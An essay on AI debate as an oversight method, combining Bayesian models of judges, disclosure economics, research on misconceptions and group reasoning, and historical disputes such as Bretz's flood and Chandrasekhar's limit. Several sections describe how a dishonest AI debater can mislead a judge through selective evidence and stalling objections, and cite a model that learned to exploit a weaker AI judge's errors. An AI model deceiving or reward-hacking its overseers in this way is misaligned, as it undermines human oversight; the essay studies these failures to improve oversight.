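Of 1,000 such defendants, 300 are guilty. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates all 300 and 300 of the 700 innocent people. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge convicts 600 people, half of them innocent, even though the prosecutor never lies and the judge understands exactly how the investigation works.

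A debate judge is usually worse off, because they don't know what the debater looked at and left out. Suppose a certain kind of supporting fact turns up 80% of the time if an answer is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Finding such a fact in a single random check has a likelihood ratio of four. But if the debater can look in ten independent places and report one success, they will find at least one 89% of the time for a false answer and almost always for a true one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12. A judge who starts at even odds and still uses a ratio of four will become 80% confident in the answer, when the evidence supports only 53%.

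An opponent can undo much of this damage by pointing out the nine places where the debater found nothing. Economists have long studied how well that works.

### When rivals bring out the whole truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the decision-maker can verify the information the parties provide.

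They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For example, a wary buyer can assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out. The seller of the best goods will then prove their quality, the seller of the next best will do the same to avoid looking worse, and so on. An unsophisticated buyer doesn't draw these conclusions from silence, and competition alone is not generally enough to protect them. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for sophistication or prior knowledge, because each party gains by revealing what the other would like to hide.

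This is encouraging for AI debate, where one side's win is the other's loss. Two copies of the same AI system also have much the same information, so neither can easily withhold information from the other.

The judge may not be able to verify what the debaters reveal. A buyer can check a product's quality by reading a certificate, but a judge who doesn't already know that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water can't verify that claim by reading it. The judge must also be able to draw the right conclusion from the facts. In the ice cube debate, the honest debater may reveal everything relevant, and the judge may still not see why those facts mean the water level stays the same.

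The cost of revealing information also has to be low. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties who cannot lie but can stay silent, and who each receive different evidence. Adding a second party doesn't change what the first reveals if disclosure is free, but it leads the first to reveal less if disclosure is costly. When a party with moderately good evidence stays silent, the decision-maker thinks worse of its case than the evidence warrants. The party expects the other side's evidence to correct part of this mistake, so it gains less by disclosing its own. As a result, the decision-maker can be worse off hearing from two parties than from one, even if the two have opposite interests.

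Their result may not carry over directly, because a debater rewarded only for winning loses nothing by speaking. But it does have a word limit, so every fact it reveals takes the place of another. Kartik and colleagues also find that the effect reverses when the two sides lose something by concealing evidence, since each then reveals more if it expects the other to. It might therefore help to penalize debaters caught withholding something relevant.

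### A debate made of single facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a small mathematical model in which word limits matter a great deal. They call it feature debate. The world is a list of facts, or "features", and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of them, between 0 and 1. The debaters know all the features and state answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, $N$ each, and cannot lie, because the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts from accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each revealed feature and arrives at an estimate $\hat f$. The first debater's reward is

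$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

so it does well if the judge ends up closer to its answer than to its opponent's. The judge doesn't allow for the fact that the debaters select what to reveal.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on $N+1$ features, the error can be as large as possible.

The trouble is clearest when a claim is true only if $K$ facts all hold. Suppose each fact has an even chance of holding. After the honest debater has revealed $m$ of them, the judge gives the claim a probability of

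$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K-m}.$$

With $K = 5$, the judge starts by giving the correct answer a probability of about 3%. Three facts raise this to 25%, four to 50%, and five to certainty. The dishonest debater needs no counterargument and can spend every turn on irrelevant features. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. The ice cube question resembles one, because the rule about floating objects does little to help a judge who doesn't also know that the bubble adds no weight and makes the cube float higher.

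The judge is unbiased in starting at 3%, since the claim is false in 31 out of 32 possible worlds. The honest debater is arguing in the one world where it is true. Kovařík and Carey derive failures like this for the worst case, but note that such failures might become normal if the judge is biased.

Debate does much better when each fact bears on the answer separately. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the judge's final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the evidence for the answer minus the evidence against it. Each debater reveals its strongest facts, and the only error comes from the evidence neither had time to use. A judge who starts too low will finish too low by the same amount, and the honest side needs that much more evidence to make up for it.

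A dishonest debater can also win by stalling. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the model. Neither affects the judge's estimate until the dishonest debater reveals the problem, which sends the estimate to zero. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix consists of several facts, answering a single objection can take several turns, and the dishonest debater can have many such objections ready. Eventually the judge runs out of patience and goes with a surface impression of the subject. The objection that the air in the bubble has weight could work this way, because it takes one line to raise but some arithmetic to answer.

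Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some failures by changing who speaks last. If the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still fail. When a claim needs more facts than the honest debater has turns, the judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order.

Unlike debaters in the model, real debaters can make a summary claim, such as "the bubble makes no difference to how much water the cube pushes aside", and leave the opponent to say which part is wrong. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate, partly because they save time.

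### When training favours the falsehood

As with the ice cube, a debater that can choose its answer will learn to defend a false one whenever it wins more often than the truth. The truth therefore has to win more than half of its debates against every false answer, because training will select whichever one does best. So Kovařík and Carey measure a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

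With the calibrated judge and one round of debate, a debater can beat an honest opponent by always giving the familiar answer, without knowing which questions the judge gets wrong. On 900 questions, both debaters give the same answer and each wins half the time. On the other 100, the familiar answer is wrong, but the judge's confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to at most 31%, so the judge still chooses the familiar one. The debater who always gives the familiar answer therefore wins 55% of all debates. Training will therefore produce a system that is right 90% of the time, the same accuracy the judge could have reached without debate.

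In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems by a weaker AI judge, without an opponent, quickly learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Adding a critic to argue against the model kept the judge's performance up, though the critic could also learn to exploit the judge if nothing in its training prevented it.

### Telling judges to ignore their first impressions

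If people will use the verdict as their answer, telling judges to ignore their prior beliefs and rule on the arguments alone can make that answer less accurate. In the earlier table, the judge then gets 800 questions right instead of 900, because misleading arguments now succeed in 180 cases where the surprising claim is false. The instruction improves accuracy only if surprising answers are true in more than 20% of the questions debated. Even then, the judge would do at least as well by continuing to use Bayes' rule with the correct percentage.

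The case for telling judges to ignore first impressions is stronger when their verdicts are used as rewards to train a system. A judge who ignores first impressions sides with the truth in 80% of disputes, whether or not it is surprising. The system is therefore rewarded more often for the truth than for a falsehood on all 1,000 questions, and if training runs to its limit, it always gives the true answer. Such a judge can be better for training even if they are less accurate in individual debates.

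The benefit of setting aside a first impression depends on the arguments favouring the truth on every question. Where they don't, the first impression gives some protection. Suppose that for 150 of the 900 familiar truths, a skilled debater can reliably make the surprising falsehood look four times as likely as the truth. A judge who starts at 9 to 1 for the truth moves to 9 to 4 and still rules correctly. A judge who has set the first impression aside rules for the falsehood in all 150 cases, and training then teaches those falsehoods. These 150 errors outnumber the 100 surprising truths on which the instruction could have helped the judge rule correctly.

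People also probably cannot follow such an instruction, since the Plymouth students still showed belief bias after being told to consider only logic.

Adding another independent round would achieve more, and judges wouldn't have to forget anything. In the two-round example, where each round favours the truth 80% of the time, surprising truths win 64% of their debates and surprising falsehoods win 4%. Training therefore favours the truth in both cases, because surprising truths win more than half the time and surprising falsehoods win less than half. However, it is hard to find a second argument that is as strong as the first and doesn't rely on the step the judge didn't accept.

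## Why misconceptions survive explanation and what changes them

A judge can apply Bayes' rule to an argument only after understanding it. Many correct explanations fail before that point because listeners interpret them using the misconception they were supposed to replace. Science teachers see this constantly, and much of the research on it comes from their classrooms.

### Intuitive physics

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey asked university students where moving objects would go. In one problem, a ball rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. It then travels in a straight line because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. Many students, including some who had taken physics courses, drew a path that kept curving. In another problem, someone drops a ball while walking. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, but roughly half the students expected it to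 fall straight down.

McCloskey argued in *Intuitive Physics* (1983) that these mistakes came from one theory. People who hold it think that throwing or pushing an object puts a force inside it, which keeps it moving and gradually runs out. They think a carried ball has no such force, so they expect it to drop straight down when released. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this with Newton's physics, in which forces act on objects from outside.

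Some of McCloskey's students called the inner force "momentum". They had attached a word from their physics lessons to the old idea, so a teacher who heard them use it might have thought they understood. A judge in the ice cube debate could do the same with the honest debater's rule that "a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water". If the judge thinks the rule is about how much space the cube takes up, they can agree with it and still think that the escaping bubble leaves a gap.

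### What has to change

Posner, Strike, Hewson and Gertzog (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, proposed four conditions under which people replace a central idea with a new one.

1. They are dissatisfied with the old idea, usually because it has failed to solve problems.
2. They find the new idea intelligible, meaning they can grasp it well enough to explore what follows from it.
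3. They find it plausible, meaning it fits what else they believe and seems able to solve the problems the old idea couldn't.
4. They find it fruitful, meaning it explains further things or suggests new questions.

A clear explanation mainly makes the correct answer intelligible. The judge who thinks the water falls may have no reason to be dissatisfied with that answer, because the idea that taking up less room lowers the water has worked in every sink and bathtub they have used. An honest debater could create some dissatisfaction by presenting a case the idea gets wrong. For example, strapping an empty box to the deck of a loaded raft makes the whole thing bigger, but the raft hardly sinks any deeper.

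Shtulman (2014) compares the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers could fit into what they already believed, with the discovery that the Earth goes round the sun, which required a new framework. The psychologist Michelene Chi traces many stubborn misconceptions to people putting a concept in the wrong category. Beginners often treat heat as a substance that objects contain, when it is a process of energy transfer. Teaching them more facts about heat does little to help, because they interpret each one as a fact about a substance.

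Andrea diSessa, a researcher on physics learning, disagrees that beginners have theories. In *Knowledge in Pieces* (1988), he described intuitive physics as a large collection of fragments, such as "more effort gives more result", which people pick up from experience and apply when a situation brings them to mind. The same person may then give an answer that fits the inner-force theory on one problem and an answer that contradicts it on the next.

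The disagreement matters for a debater who has only a few hundred characters. If the judge holds a theory, or has a concept in the wrong category, a short exchange is unlikely to dislodge it. But if the judge holds fragments, the honest debater may only need to bring a better one to mind. Epstein's explanation of the ice cube does this by using two things the listener already believes: that moving a bubble to the top of the ice doesn't change the ice's weight, and that a bubble popping in the open air has no effect on the water below.

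### Old ideas in people who know the science

Learning the right answer doesn't remove the wrong one. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 scientific statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half the statements ("The moon revolves around the Earth") and conflict on the other half ("The Earth revolves around the sun"). Both halves covered the same relationships in ten subjects, in sentences of similar length.

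The students did worse on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, averaging about 84% correct when intuition and science agreed and 63% when they conflicted. They were also 0.1 to 0.6 seconds slower on the conflicting statements, depending on the subject, a delay that was statistically significant in eight subjects. The delay remained when only correct answers were counted. The better-known version of the study, published in 2012, tested 150 students on 200 such statements, according to Scientific American. Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* quotes the study's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions.

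Some of these students may never have learned the science properly. In mechanics, they got only 50% of the conflicting statements right, no better than guessing. Shtulman and Valcarcel describe an earlier study in which Yale biology professors classified plants as living things more slowly and less accurately than they did animals. Poor learning is a less likely explanation for that result. Shtulman et al. also found that the conflict persists in people who learned the science more than forty years ago.

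In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young give an example similar to the ice cube. People are slower and less accurate when verifying that bubbles have weight than when verifying that bricks do.

The errors are more worrying than the half-second delay, which won't decide a debate that a judge has several minutes to read. According to *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, science students tend to fall back on intuition when they are burdened or under pressure, and a judge working through many technical exchanges may be both. So hiring judges who once studied the subject may not remove the plausibility disadvantage.

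### What works in classrooms

The best-known evidence on physics teaching is Richard Hake's survey of 62 introductory courses with about 6,500 students, *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods* (1998). Students took a test on forces and motion at the start and end of their course. Many of its wrong options are common misconceptions, so a student who has only memorised formulas tends to choose them. Hake measured each class's gain as a share of the gain still possible:

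$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{starting score}}{100 - \text{starting score}}.$$

The 14 courses taught mainly through lectures had an average gain of 0.23, while the 48 that had students work on problems and discuss them with immediate feedback averaged 0.48. A class that starts at 40% would finish at about 54% with lectures and 69% with interactive teaching. Hake didn't assign classes to methods at random, and many teachers had volunteered their results, so better teachers may account for part of the difference. Even after months of teaching, the interactive classes gained on average less than half of what they could have.

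Refutation texts are much closer to what a debater can do. The writer states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. For the ice cube, one might begin: "You may think the water falls because the bubble leaves a gap. It doesn't, because the bubble made the ice float higher instead of pushing extra water aside." In *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, Schroeder and Kucera (2022) combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that refutation texts had an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations over other texts. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text would score better than about 66% of the comparison group. This is a useful improvement from a few sentences, but many readers will keep the misconception.

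In an AI debate, the opponent will usually state the misconception, so the honest debater doesn't have to. But the opponent can also answer the refutation, which doesn't happen in a textbook.

Students can also correct each other without a teacher. In peer instruction, a method that the physicist Eric Mazur developed at Harvard, students answer a question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again. In *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions*, Smith and colleagues (2009) tested whether students learn from the discussion or simply copy whoever seems to know. After the discussion, but before learning the right answer, students in a genetics course of 350 answered a new question alone that used the same idea. On average, 52% were right at first, 68% after discussion and 73% on the new question. Of those who had switched from a wrong answer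 to the right one, 77% also got the new question right, so most of them had probably learned something.

### Groups and demonstrable answers

The most direct evidence that argument can defeat a wrong intuition comes from experiments in which groups solve puzzles. Whether argument succeeds depends on the kind of puzzle. *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) calls an answer demonstrable when four conditions hold.

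1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve it themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

When these conditions hold, a single member with the right answer can usually persuade the rest, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins".

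In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss the task in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that 70% to 80% solved it in groups, compared with 10% to 20% alone.

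Trouche and colleagues used another puzzle to test whether arguments or confident people produce such results. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

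Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% solved it after discussing it in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had the right answer before the discussion, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of those groups, one student persuaded several others who had all agreed on the wrong answer. The student who was right was not always the most confident. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new puzzles alone. The answer to one of these really was "cannot be determined", so students could not solve both just by saying yes.

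Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, then tried larger groups, where the right answer could spread only if people who had just been persuaded could persuade others. They divided 226 first-year students into 12 groups averaging 19 people. The students first worked alone on the bat-and-ball problem and the Linda problem for a few minutes. In six groups, they then discussed the problems with their neighbours, while in the other six they could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

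The right answer spread quickly in the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had it at first. Seeing neighbours' answers without talking didn't speed up improvement on either problem. Many of the students who started out wrong had rated their confidence 10 out of 10. But one group that began the discussion without anyone knowing the right answer never found it.

Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in several countries, including managers and psychologists of reasoning, to estimate how much discussion improves performance on the Wason task, and every sample underestimated it. A sceptic's feeling that debate could never overcome a strong intuition is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

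### When people read an argument and can't discuss it

A judge reads a debate without taking part in it, and Trouche and colleagues also tested how people respond to arguments they only read. In several experiments, people solved a problem, read a short argument from an earlier participant for a different answer, and could then change their minds. Between 39% and 49% of those who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Nobody switched in the 79 cases where someone with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one.

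The version closest to an AI debate showed everyone one argument for each answer to the Linda puzzle. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 5 had solved it beforehand and kept their answer, and 21 of the other 50 switched to the right answer. This raised support for the right answer from 9% to 47%, but a debater trained on verdicts like these would still do slightly better by defending the wrong one. With so few people, the true share could easily be above or below half.

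Claidière and colleagues used the same puzzle and varied what came with the argument. The table shows how many people who started with the usual wrong answer switched to the right one.

| What people received | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| News that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer | 0% |
| The same news, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| News that 45 of 50 had given the wrong answer, with an argument for each answer | 47% |
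| An incomplete argument for the right answer | 22% |
| A complete argument for the right answer | 50% |
| The experimenters' word for the right answer | 39% |
| The experimenters' word and a complete argument | 78% |

The incomplete arguments gave only the gist, such as that the answer is the same whether or not Linda is married. They were less than half as persuasive as complete ones. A tight word limit may therefore badly hurt the honest debater, because it forces them to leave out steps that the judge then has to supply. Most people who were persuaded by an incomplete argument could write out the full one afterwards, so they had reconstructed the reasoning and not just accepted the conclusion.

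Complete arguments were also about as persuasive at the end of an eight-generation chain as at the start. Each participant in the chain read an argument written by someone the previous argument had persuaded.

### Where groups go wrong

Trouche and colleagues found an exception when they asked 151 French ten-year-olds how much a collector makes if he buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90.

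The answer is €20, because he pays €140 in all and receives €160. Many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than he sold it for feels like a loss.

On two other puzzles, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 did, and confident children with the wrong answer often won the argument. The children who were right could do the sum, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they couldn't explain what was wrong with the €10 answer. Likewise, an honest debater may need to prove that the level stays the same and also explain, as a refutation text does, why the bubble story is wrong.

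Trouche and colleagues describe another case of confidence prevailing over accuracy, an earlier study in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

Discussion can make people do worse on a problem when they lack a concept it requires. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which is how fast something turns. Groups did worse after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children with the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, given what everyone in the group knew.

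How demonstrable the answer to the ice cube question is depends on what the judge already knows. For a judge who accepts that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the answer is nearly as demonstrable as the answer to the Linda puzzle. A judge who has never learned the rule can't recognise a correct solution that relies on it, so Laughlin and Ellis's third condition fails.

### What carries over to an AI debate

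The experiments with written arguments are the most applicable to AI debate. They were short, and the readers didn't know or trust the writers, but valid arguments still persuaded far more people than invalid ones. Mercier argues that people reason better when they evaluate other people's arguments than when they produce their own, and a debate judge only has to evaluate arguments.

But the wrong arguments in these experiments were honest mistakes by other participants, and nobody had refined them to deceive. To test whether people fall for an argument that merely looks good, Trouche and colleagues changed the question about Linda so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the old argument for "yes" alongside one for the right answer. Only 1 of 26 people who had started with the right answer switched. This is reassuring about misleading arguments for surprising answers,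 but a dishonest debater who defends "the water level falls" has an easier task, because the judge already finds that answer intuitive.

The near-perfect record of groups is harder to apply to AI debate. Group members had no assigned reason to defend the error, so anyone who saw the mistake could drop it and help persuade the others, whereas a dishonest debater keeps defending it. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion seems to help when people disagree but have common incentives.

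People can learn even when their incentives compete. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), people who worked on the Wason task through competitive auctions learned as much as people in ordinary groups. The paper attributes this partly to payoffs that gave them feedback on their choices. Judges can get such feedback in practice debates with known answers, but not on the questions AI debate is meant for.

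Classroom results carry over least to AI debate. Hake's students had a whole course and a teacher they had reason to believe. In Claidière and colleagues' experiments, the experimenters' backing raised the success rate of a complete argument from about 50% to 78%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Neither AI debater has this advantage, since both claim to be right and the judge knows one may be lying. Citing an outside authority is a poor substitute. When people read another participant's report that the experimenters had confirmed the right answer, only 4 of 28 changed their minds. Mercier et al. (2019) likewise found in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* that people deferred to an expert much less after reading about the expert's competence than after seeing it for themselves.

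Lack of time is a smaller obstacle when an answer can be demonstrated, since even the large groups finished within about 20 minutes. Group members could also say what they didn't understand, and whoever had the right answer could try another explanation. In the simplest form of AI debate, the judge only reads, so the honest debater has to guess which step the judge doubts. Letting judges ask questions would help, though the dishonest debater would learn from the questions too.

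## Correct positions that lost expert and public debates

In the puzzle experiments, anyone who knew the answer could write out the proof in a few lines. Disputes outside the laboratory are often harder. In the five cases below, most people judging the dispute at the time rejected a position that later evidence or a proof supports. Some defenders of these positions had a complete argument but couldn't convey it, while others were still missing part of theirs. Better debate rules might have helped the first group, but couldn't have supplied what the second group lacked.

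### Bretz's flood had no source of water

The Channeled Scabland is a region of eastern Washington state where bare black rock is cut into dry canyons, basins and abandoned waterfalls. In 1923 J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, proposed that a single enormous flood had carved it during the ice age. He defended the idea on 12 January 1927 before the Geological Society of Washington, in Washington, D.C. Most of his listeners worked for the United States Geological Survey.

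Baker (2023), in *J Harlen Bretz and the Cataclysmic Late Pleistocene Mega-Flooding Origin*, explains why the claim sounded so bad. Geologists had built their subject on uniformitarianism, the principle that processes we can observe today, given enough time, explain the landscape. On this view, rivers cut canyons slowly, and invoking a giant flood seemed like a return to the catastrophes an earlier school of geologists had relied on.

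National Geographic (2017) calls the meeting a "beatdown", and University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy* reports that some geologists of the time called it "a lynching". *The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008) gives a less dramatic account. Several audience members read prepared criticisms, and Bretz answered them at the meeting and later in print. Some of the criticisms were poor. W. C. Alden thought his own objections very serious, though he had never visited the area. Oscar Meinzer accepted that four outlets from one basin had floors at about the same height, which is what a single flood would produce. He suggested that a river had cut them one at a time and that ground movements had later happened to level them.

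The objection about water was much stronger. A colleague of Bretz's had estimated the flow at about 160 cubic kilometres a day. Bretz thought a volcano under the ice sheet or a sudden warm spell had melted the ice. James Gilluly calculated that neither could have released that much water, and neither turned out to be the source.

J. T. Pardee, who was in the audience, knew of a better source of water. In 1910 he had described Glacial Lake Missoula, which an ice dam had once held back in Montana. It contained about 2,000 cubic kilometres, enough to supply the estimated flow for about twelve days. Pardee made only a minor comment at the meeting, but he had suggested the lake to Bretz in a letter in 1925. Bretz resisted the idea because he thought that the lake was too small and too recent, and that ice had covered the ground between it and the scablands. He changed his mind in 1928.

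The dispute continued after the source of the water was found. In 1938 Richard Foster Flint of Yale, who later wrote the field's most widely used textbooks, still attributed part of the scablands to "leisurely streams with normal discharge". Then in 1940 Pardee told a meeting in Seattle about gravel ripples up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart on the floor of the old lake, which showed that it had emptied suddenly. Pardee didn't say where the water had gone, but his listeners worked it out. On the field trip that followed, several of them argued for the flood against Flint's explanations. Surveys in the 1950s found giant ripples in the scablands too, including on a surface that Flint had described as a river terrace, and by the 1960s the evidence for the flood was overwhelming.

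Bretz did much better when his audience could examine the canyons themselves, which they couldn't do from a meeting room on the other side of the country. After a critic, E. T. Hodge, insisted on debating him in Pullman, close to the scablands, Bretz suggested that everyone drive out to see them. On the way he sieved the soil with a kitchen colander. It was all silt above a certain height but contained pebbles of basalt and granite below it, which showed how high the water had reached. A listener can follow that test without knowing any hydraulics, and an honest debater with a surprising answer would do well to look for a similar one.

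Bretz's original claim also needed correcting. In 1927 he had defended a single flood, but *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland* (Bretz, 1969) describes repeated outbursts from the lake.

### Wegener had no mechanism for drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and to signs of ancient climates that were hard to explain if the continents had always been where they are now.

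Alfred Wegener did not attend the 1926 New York symposium on his theory of continental drift, though NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* says he sat there smoking while speakers insulted him. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, says that Wegener never visited North America, and could find no record of exactly who attended or what they said. The symposium lasted one evening, and in 1928 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists published a volume of 15 papers, some by people who had probably not been present either. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the evening mattered little compared with this volume, and that two American geologists, Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert, finished off the theory with coordinated articles in 1932.

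The volume did not reject drift unanimously either. Its editor, the Dutch oil geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory and wrote by far the longest paper. Joseph Singewald thought drift quite probable but did not find Wegener's reasoning wholly convincing. Among the opponents, Schuchert reported that fitting the Americas against Europe and Africa left discrepancies of up to 1,500 miles. He also found that the two sides shared at most 5% of their fossil species, when they should have shared 50% to 75% if they had been one continent. Chester Longwell pointed out that geophysicists knew of only tiny forces acting sideways on the continents.

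Longwell had pointed out that the theory lacked a mechanism, and textbooks usually give this as the reason it failed. Oreskes disagrees in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*. According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, she argues that accepting drift would have required American geologists to give up their deepest beliefs and their working methods. Van der Gracht had reminded his colleagues that geologists already accepted that huge sheets of rock had slid over one another in the Alps, though nobody could explain how. In the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a mechanism for drift, slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust, but most American geologists still rejected the theory. This only partly supports Oreskes's view, because nobody could yet show that the currents existed.

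The old theories also had problems. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes Longwell himself, writing in 1926, that drift "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas". So some of the judges were already dissatisfied with existing ideas, which Posner and colleagues consider necessary for changing one's mind, but this wasn't enough to change theirs.

Geologists elsewhere were more receptive to the same evidence. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that Americans were the most hostile, and that few of them did research in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence was. Pellegrini (2019) describes one historian's view that Wegener and those like him cared mainly about whether a theory was plausible and agreed with the laws of nature, while British and American geologists wanted proof that the phenomenon existed. The result of a debate can therefore depend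 on the judge's standard of proof, and debaters who don't know that standard may make arguments that don't address it.

Wegener's case for drift was also hard to argue in a limited space because it relied on many resemblances between continents, each of them weak evidence alone. In 1927 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a detailed comparison of Africa and South America. Schuchert reviewed it, counted 51 points of resemblance, and admitted that answering them all would take more space than the book itself and that quite a number would survive. He still preferred his own explanation, a land bridge that had since sunk. Krill, who calls his own book revisionist, objects that a land bridge might explain shared fossils but not matching rocks and mountain ranges.

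In 1926, nobody could check Wegener's claim that continents move. He hoped astronomers would measure the movement directly, but it was only a few centimetres a year, too little for the instruments of the time. The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor in the 1960s. Molten rock rises along mid-ocean ridges and, as it hardens, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. Surveys found matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the ridges, as expected if the sea floor is spreading. Most geologists accepted drift within a few years.

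### Chandrasekhar had a complete argument

A white dwarf is the small, dense remnant of a star that has used up its fuel. The pressure of its tightly packed electrons holds it up against gravity. In 1930, on a voyage from India to England, the 19-year-old Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar worked out that this pressure can't support a white dwarf above a certain mass.

Consider a star of mass $M$ and density $\rho$. To resist gravity, it needs a central pressure proportional to $M^{2/3}\rho^{4/3}$. Electrons that move slowly supply a pressure proportional to $\rho^{5/3}$, which rises faster with density than the pressure needed. A heavy star can therefore shrink until its electrons hold it up. But as the star gets denser, its electrons approach the speed of light, and relativity changes the pressure they supply to one proportional to $\rho^{4/3}$. The two sides then balance when

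$$K\rho^{4/3} = C\,M^{2/3}\rho^{4/3},$$

where $K$ and $C$ are constants. The density cancels, leaving one possible mass, $M = (K/C)^{3/2}$. If a star is heavier than this, further shrinking doesn't help, because gravity grows as fast as the pressure. Chandrasekhar first put the limit at 0.91 times the mass of the Sun. He later revised it to 1.44 when estimates of what stars are made of changed.

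Chandrasekhar presented his improved calculations to the Royal Astronomical Society in London in January 1935. Arthur Eddington, the leading astrophysicist of the time, had arranged to speak next. MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute* recounts that Eddington attacked the physics behind the formula, not the mathematics, saying that it improperly combined relativity with a quantum theory that ignored relativity. He also thought that some natural law must stop stars "from behaving in this absurd way".

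The decisive question was whether the relativistic formula for pressure applied to electrons inside a star, and few of the astronomers present could judge that. One astronomer there, William McCrea, later said that Eddington's arguments were "superficially satisfying to me", and that he had let the matter rest because they satisfied Eddington. No observations at the time could distinguish between the two theories.

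Specialists who could judge Chandrasekhar's argument accepted it almost at once, although it had failed to persuade astronomers. Chandrasekhar wrote to the physicist Léon Rosenfeld, who was working with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Rosenfeld replied that he and Bohr could see no meaning in Eddington's statements. Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli agreed with Chandrasekhar but said they were too busy to get involved. Chandrasekhar and Christian Møller published a reply in 1935, Rudolf Peierls supported part of the physics the next year, and Paul Dirac, Peierls and Maurice Pryce published a further rebuttal in 1942.

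Some of the resistance to Chandrasekhar's limit concerned what happens to a star above it, which his proof didn't need to answer. According to MacTutor, Ralph Fowler and Arthur Milne, two British scientists who saw his early work, were sceptical because they didn't know what would happen to such a star. Physics Today's *Placing Chandra's work in historical context* adds that the limit contradicted Milne's own theory of how every star is built. In 1936 Eddington mocked Chandrasekhar for letting a heavy star contract until "heaven knows what becomes of it", although Chandrasekhar had suggested the year before that such stars might shed mass until they fell below the limit. A dishonest debater can likewise attack a claim's strange consequence when the claim itself is hard to fault.

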